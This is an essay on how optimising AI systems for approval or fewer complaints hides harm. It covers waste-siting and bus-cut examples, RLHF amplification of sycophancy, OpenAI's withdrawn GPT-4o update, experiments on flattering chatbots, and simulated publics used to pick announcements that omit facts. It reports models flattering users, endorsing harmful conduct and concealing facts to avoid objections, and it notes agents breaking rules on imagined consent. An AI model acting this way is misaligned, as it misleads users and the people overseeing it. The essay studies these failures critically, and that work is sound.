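People are more likely to protest if they think it might help. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political scientist John Gaventa studied an Appalachian mining valley where a London-based company owned most of the land and paid little tax on it. The residents had plenty to complain about but mostly stayed quiet. Gaventa argued that they had learned from repeated defeats not to try.

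Suppose a city has to put a waste depot in one of two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 residents.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost per resident | 4 points | 6 points |
| Share who would protest | 30% | 5% |
| Protesters | 300 | 50 |
| Total welfare lost | 4,000 points | 6,000 points |

A system that minimises protest puts the depot in the south, where it does more harm. If losing makes the south's residents even less likely to protest, the system will put the next unwanted building there too.

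Human consultants have given this kind of advice. In 1984, Cerrell Associates advised the California Waste Management Board on where waste-burning plants would meet the least resistance. The firm observed that people of all incomes resent such plants but that better-off people have more resources to fight them, and it recommended keeping them away from better-off neighbourhoods.

One fix is to predict harm instead of protest, which would put the depot in the north. A language model might help by interviewing thousands of people who would never attend a public meeting. But people who have lowered their expectations may also tell an interviewer that they are content, an objection the economist Amartya Sen made to measuring welfare by satisfaction. The system would also need facts that don't depend on how people say they feel, such as rents, journey times and asthma rates.

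### Calm without improvement

The umbrella shop's program could prevent complaints by keeping the price at $12, or by showing each customer a private price on her phone so nobody finds out what the others paid. If the program's reward depends only on the number of complaints, both methods score equally well, and the second makes more money.

An AI that plans a city's bus service would have similar choices. It could remove buses gradually, one a week, so that no single cut made the news, send riders a persuasive letter, or move the cut to a route whose riders rarely write to the council. Reinforcement learning would strengthen whichever of these reduced complaints most easily.

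Designers could instead reward the system for how people feel once they know all the facts and have lived with the plan for a year. That would greatly reduce the reward for concealment. It would do less about the riders who never write, and a year is a long time to wait for a training signal. Designers also tend to use the signals they already have, usually immediate ones such as ratings and complaints, as they have with language models.

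### How training on approval produces flattery

A sycophantic model puts pleasing people ahead of telling the truth or giving good advice. It avoids angering the person it is talking to, even when doing so harms that person or others.

The usual explanation for why language models tend to agree with users is that developers train them on human approval. Developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) points out that people tend to see agreement with the user as a mark of quality, so the reward model learns to give agreement itself a high score.

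A slight bias in the ratings can become a strong habit. In a standard version of this training, which also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, the odds of a flattering answer change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(g / β)

Here *g* is how much higher the flattering answer scores than the honest one, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a *g* of about 0.2. Suppose also that the model starts out flattering people 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If β is 0.1, the new odds are about 1.85, and the model flatters people 65% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 93% of the time.

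*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence for this amplification in real models is mostly observational. It proposes modified training that prevents agreement from rising and otherwise keeps the result as close as possible to that of ordinary training. But *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of data about which answers people prefer can remove the problem.

Approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. On a test of social flattery, for instance, OLMo 3 scored 53% before the imitation stage, 84%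 after it and 88% after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

This moves some of the responsibility from the raters to the developers who chose the examples. Human approval could still be part of the cause, because existing models write some of the example answers that companies use, and flattery may pass from one model to the next through those answers. The three models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and at least one company has blamed approval for a failure in its own product.

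### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, which Willison quotes,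 the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the user data looked good.

OpenAI also wrote that the model had been "fueling anger". ChatGPT's users were pleased, but some were pleased because it told them they were right to be furious with someone else. A system can therefore make people less angry at it while increasing the total amount of anger.

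### What flattery does to its users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When statements described harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

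The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined having been at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Two of the three experiments had already appeared in a preprint in October 2025. The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' answers, compared with the critical one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

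| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to come back. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Like the bus riders who never write to the council, that person gives no feedback, because they aren't in the conversation and can't rate the replies.

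The experiments have no neutral condition, so the critical replies may explain part of the difference by making people more apologetic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice and got a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

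Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take the flattery into account and use the information that comes with it. That is plausible for an investment, where the chatbot can supply useful facts, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. The two studies also differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an even more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may gain little by adding more flattery.

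### Current models

Older tests may miss some of the sycophancy in recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran several of these tests, including one that checks whether models abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 results. But on a small sample of ten requests for personal advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 emotionally validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people.

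Longer conversations expose more sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models by having another AI play users who keep pressing for the answer they want over five messages. One such user, anxious about a performance review, wants help manipulating test data. The researchers scored the models separately for sycophancy and for coldness, meaning ignoring or misrepresenting what users had said about their feelings or circumstances.

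Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26% of the conversations, the lowest rate, but was cold in 26% of those designed to test for coldness. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate at 64%. Five of the eight models failed in about half the conversations or more. Almost all the failures came after the first reply, so one-question tests miss them. The rates don't measure how often flattery happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the conversations to provoke it and favoured ones in which a DeepSeek model had failed.

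The researchers also tried giving the models different instructions.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

A model that ignores whether people are upset therefore fails in a different way. The last set of instructions did fairly well on both counts, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

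It isn't clear whether models are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' typical opening messages to 102 other models and found no upward trend. But Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that found nearly half of language models' known weaknesses had disappeared while sycophancy had grown. Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same models through their apps and developer interfaces.

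### Testing messages on a simulated public

A sycophantic model adapts to one person at a time, but a city with a simulated public could adapt its message to a whole population. It could try thousands of announcements on the personas and publish the one that provokes the least opposition. Bang and colleagues warn that people could misuse simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale.

Suppose one announcement of a school timetable mentions that some children will finish at 1:30, and 40% of the personas object. Another leaves this out, and 25% object. A program that minimises objections picks the second. Every sentence in that announcement may be true, but parents learn about the early finish only when it is too late to argue.

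Such a program might also exaggerate the effect of a message, as Park and colleagues' digital twins did with other experiments. Bang and colleagues found that framing news stories differently shifted real people's views on public spending by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but shifted the views of simple personas run on one open model by 0.64. A city relying on these personas could publish a plan, wrongly believing that a clever announcement had made it acceptable.

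The same method has honest uses. Some anger comes from misunderstanding, as with the false rumours about Walmart's shelf labels, and a simulated public can show which paragraph confuses people. A city could make misuse harder by publishing the announcements it rejected and why it rejected them, because an official who left out the 1:30 finish to avoid parents' objections would not want to put that reason in writing.

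### Treating anger as evidence

One alternative is to treat predicted anger as a reason to investigate a plan, without counting it against the plan. This requires separating insistence from evidence, as Pulipaka and colleagues' scoring rules do for a chatbot. If a user is convinced that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, the chatbot shouldn't agree just because she insists, but it should change its mind if she produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

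An example shows why investigation is needed. Suppose a plan is equally likely to do real harm or merely to end an unfair advantage, and people protest 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. A protest then raises the probability of real harm from 50% to 67%, and silence lowers it to 25%, so neither is conclusive. Now suppose the people affected have largely given up, and protest 10% of the time if the plan harms them and 5% if it doesn't. Silence then lowers the probability of harm only to 49%. A city learns almost nothing from a lack of complaints in a group like this, so it has to investigate.

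In Little Rock, an investigation would have found that white families were losing an exclusive school and that Black families had been denied an equal one. The board would have gone ahead with desegregation and used the forecast to plan the students' protection. The investigation might also have found anger that had caused no disorder, because Black parents had every reason to be angry but strong reasons not to show it. Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when expressing it makes things worse for the angry person.

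Philosophers disagree about how far to trust anger as a guide. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that it usually includes a wish for payback, which does nothing to repair the wrong. That wish is less of a problem if anger only prompts an inquiry. In practice, though, the planner often conducts the inquiry and has an interest in concluding that opponents are selfish or confused.

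### What people could reasonably accept

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, would have AI systems look for decisions that the people affected would agree to. Contractualism is the view that the right rules are those people would accept in a fair negotiation. Since a machine can't convene everyone for every decision, it would simulate the negotiation when the stakes are high or the case is unusual, and follow established rules otherwise. One way to score an outcome is to multiply everyone's gains:

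mutual benefit = Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Each Δu is how much better off a person is with an agreement than without one. If we treat each group of residents in the bus example as one negotiator, the minority would refuse plans A and B because both leave it worse off than no change. Plan C gives the majority 1 point and the minority nothing, so its product is zero. If the city could design a plan that gave the majority 0.7 and the minority 0.3, the product would be 0.21 and that plan would win, although its average gain per resident is lower than plan C's.

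This approach avoids several of the earlier problems. Levine and colleagues require an agreement to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, which rules out the persuasive letter and the hidden price. A simulated negotiation also includes people who would never protest, if the system knows their interests. Earlier simulations of the public give reason to doubt that it would know them.

Little Rock is a harder case, because white families who regard desegregation as a loss can veto it if negotiation starts from segregated schools. Levine and colleagues mention another version of contractualism, which asks for a solution that nobody could *reasonably* reject. A wish to keep other people's children out is not a reasonable ground, so the plan is acceptable under this version. Critics of contractualism object that the result then depends entirely on the word "reasonably", because one needs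 to know what is fair before one can say whose refusal counts.

The experiment by Levine and colleagues doesn't test plans that are justified but unpopular. They gave models 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. Models that followed rules did well on the easy half and badly on the hard half. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but produced much more text, and letting the model choose its method gave results in between. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases breaking the rule benefited even the person the rule protected, whereas an unpopular plan has losers who would say no. Teaching agents to break rules because they imagine the owner would consent is also risky.

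### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role and use people's preferences only as data for learning those standards. A good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever earns the best reviews, though complaints may show her that she has been careless. On this view, a thumbs-up is some evidence that ChatGPT gave good advice, but developers make a mistake when they train it to maximize thumbs-ups.

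A system in the role of a school planner would have to obey the law, treat children equally and explain its decisions, however many parents objected. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, those duties required Little Rock to desegregate. The planner would also have had to give notice and arrange protection, as a competent official would. The right timetable for Boston's schools would be less clear, because the planner would have conflicting duties to spend money well, protect teenagers' sleep and avoid needless disruption, and the role doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

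A role can also be unjust. Before 1954, running segregated schools was part of a superintendent's job in Arkansas, and a machine that had learned the job from the most respected superintendents would have done the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the standards, which would have given Black families a say that Arkansas denied them, but would also have allowed white families to refuse to agree.
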